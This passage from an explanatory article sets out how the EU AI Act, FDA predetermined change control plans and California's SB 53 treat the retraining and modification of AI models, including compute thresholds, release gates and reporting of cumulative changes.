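| 500 million | 10,000 | 5.7 years |
| 5 billion | 1,000 | 7 months |

The calculation also depends on which computation counts. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training examples, even those the company later discards. If the shop generated eight answers and trained on the best one, all eight would count. Training a reward model doesn't count, and neither does purely diagnostic testing. It is unclear whether to count the computation used for a judge's scores when they also select the training data, because the scoring is then not purely diagnostic.

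If the shop crossed the threshold, it would have to document only its changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which also describes fine-tuners as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. If the original model posed systemic risk, the shop would also have to assess and reduce the risks of its modified version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

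### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

US law has a more developed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Since December 2022, a statute has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The shop's chatbot isn't a medical device, so it doesn't need such a plan.

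Suppose a company sells software that looks for foot ulcers in photographs, and wants to retrain it after every 500 mistakes. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends a plan with three parts. In the first, the company describes the specific changes it plans, such as better detection in photographs from new phones, and whether software or staff will implement them. A promise to fix whatever users complain about would be too vague, because nobody could test the changes in advance.

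The second part is the protocol for making each change, which covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The protocol should also include the trigger for retraining and the evidence behind it. If only a quarter of an evaluator's flags were right, as in the invented service, 500 flags would contain about 125 real mistakes. The plan should therefore specify whether doctors confirm the mistakes before they count towards the trigger. It should also specify what results a new version must achieve.

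In the third part, the company assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. This assessment deals with accumulated changes more directly than the EU definition does. If the company later wants the model to detect a different disease, the plan won't cover that change, and the ordinary rules on new applications apply.

The statute also limits drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved. A release gate can similarly guard against a series of small losses by comparing each new model with a fixed older version.

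### California's rule for frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer has to count its retraining rounds. The shop's 8-billion-weight model was trained with about 1/140 of the threshold.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

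These large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so they have considerable freedom over the criterion, but they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their own framework.

A developer that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one might never have to publish another report, however much the model changed over a year. Comparing each checkpoint with the version covered by the last published report would prevent this. The law doesn't require that comparison, but a developer could write it into its framework, which would make it enforceable.
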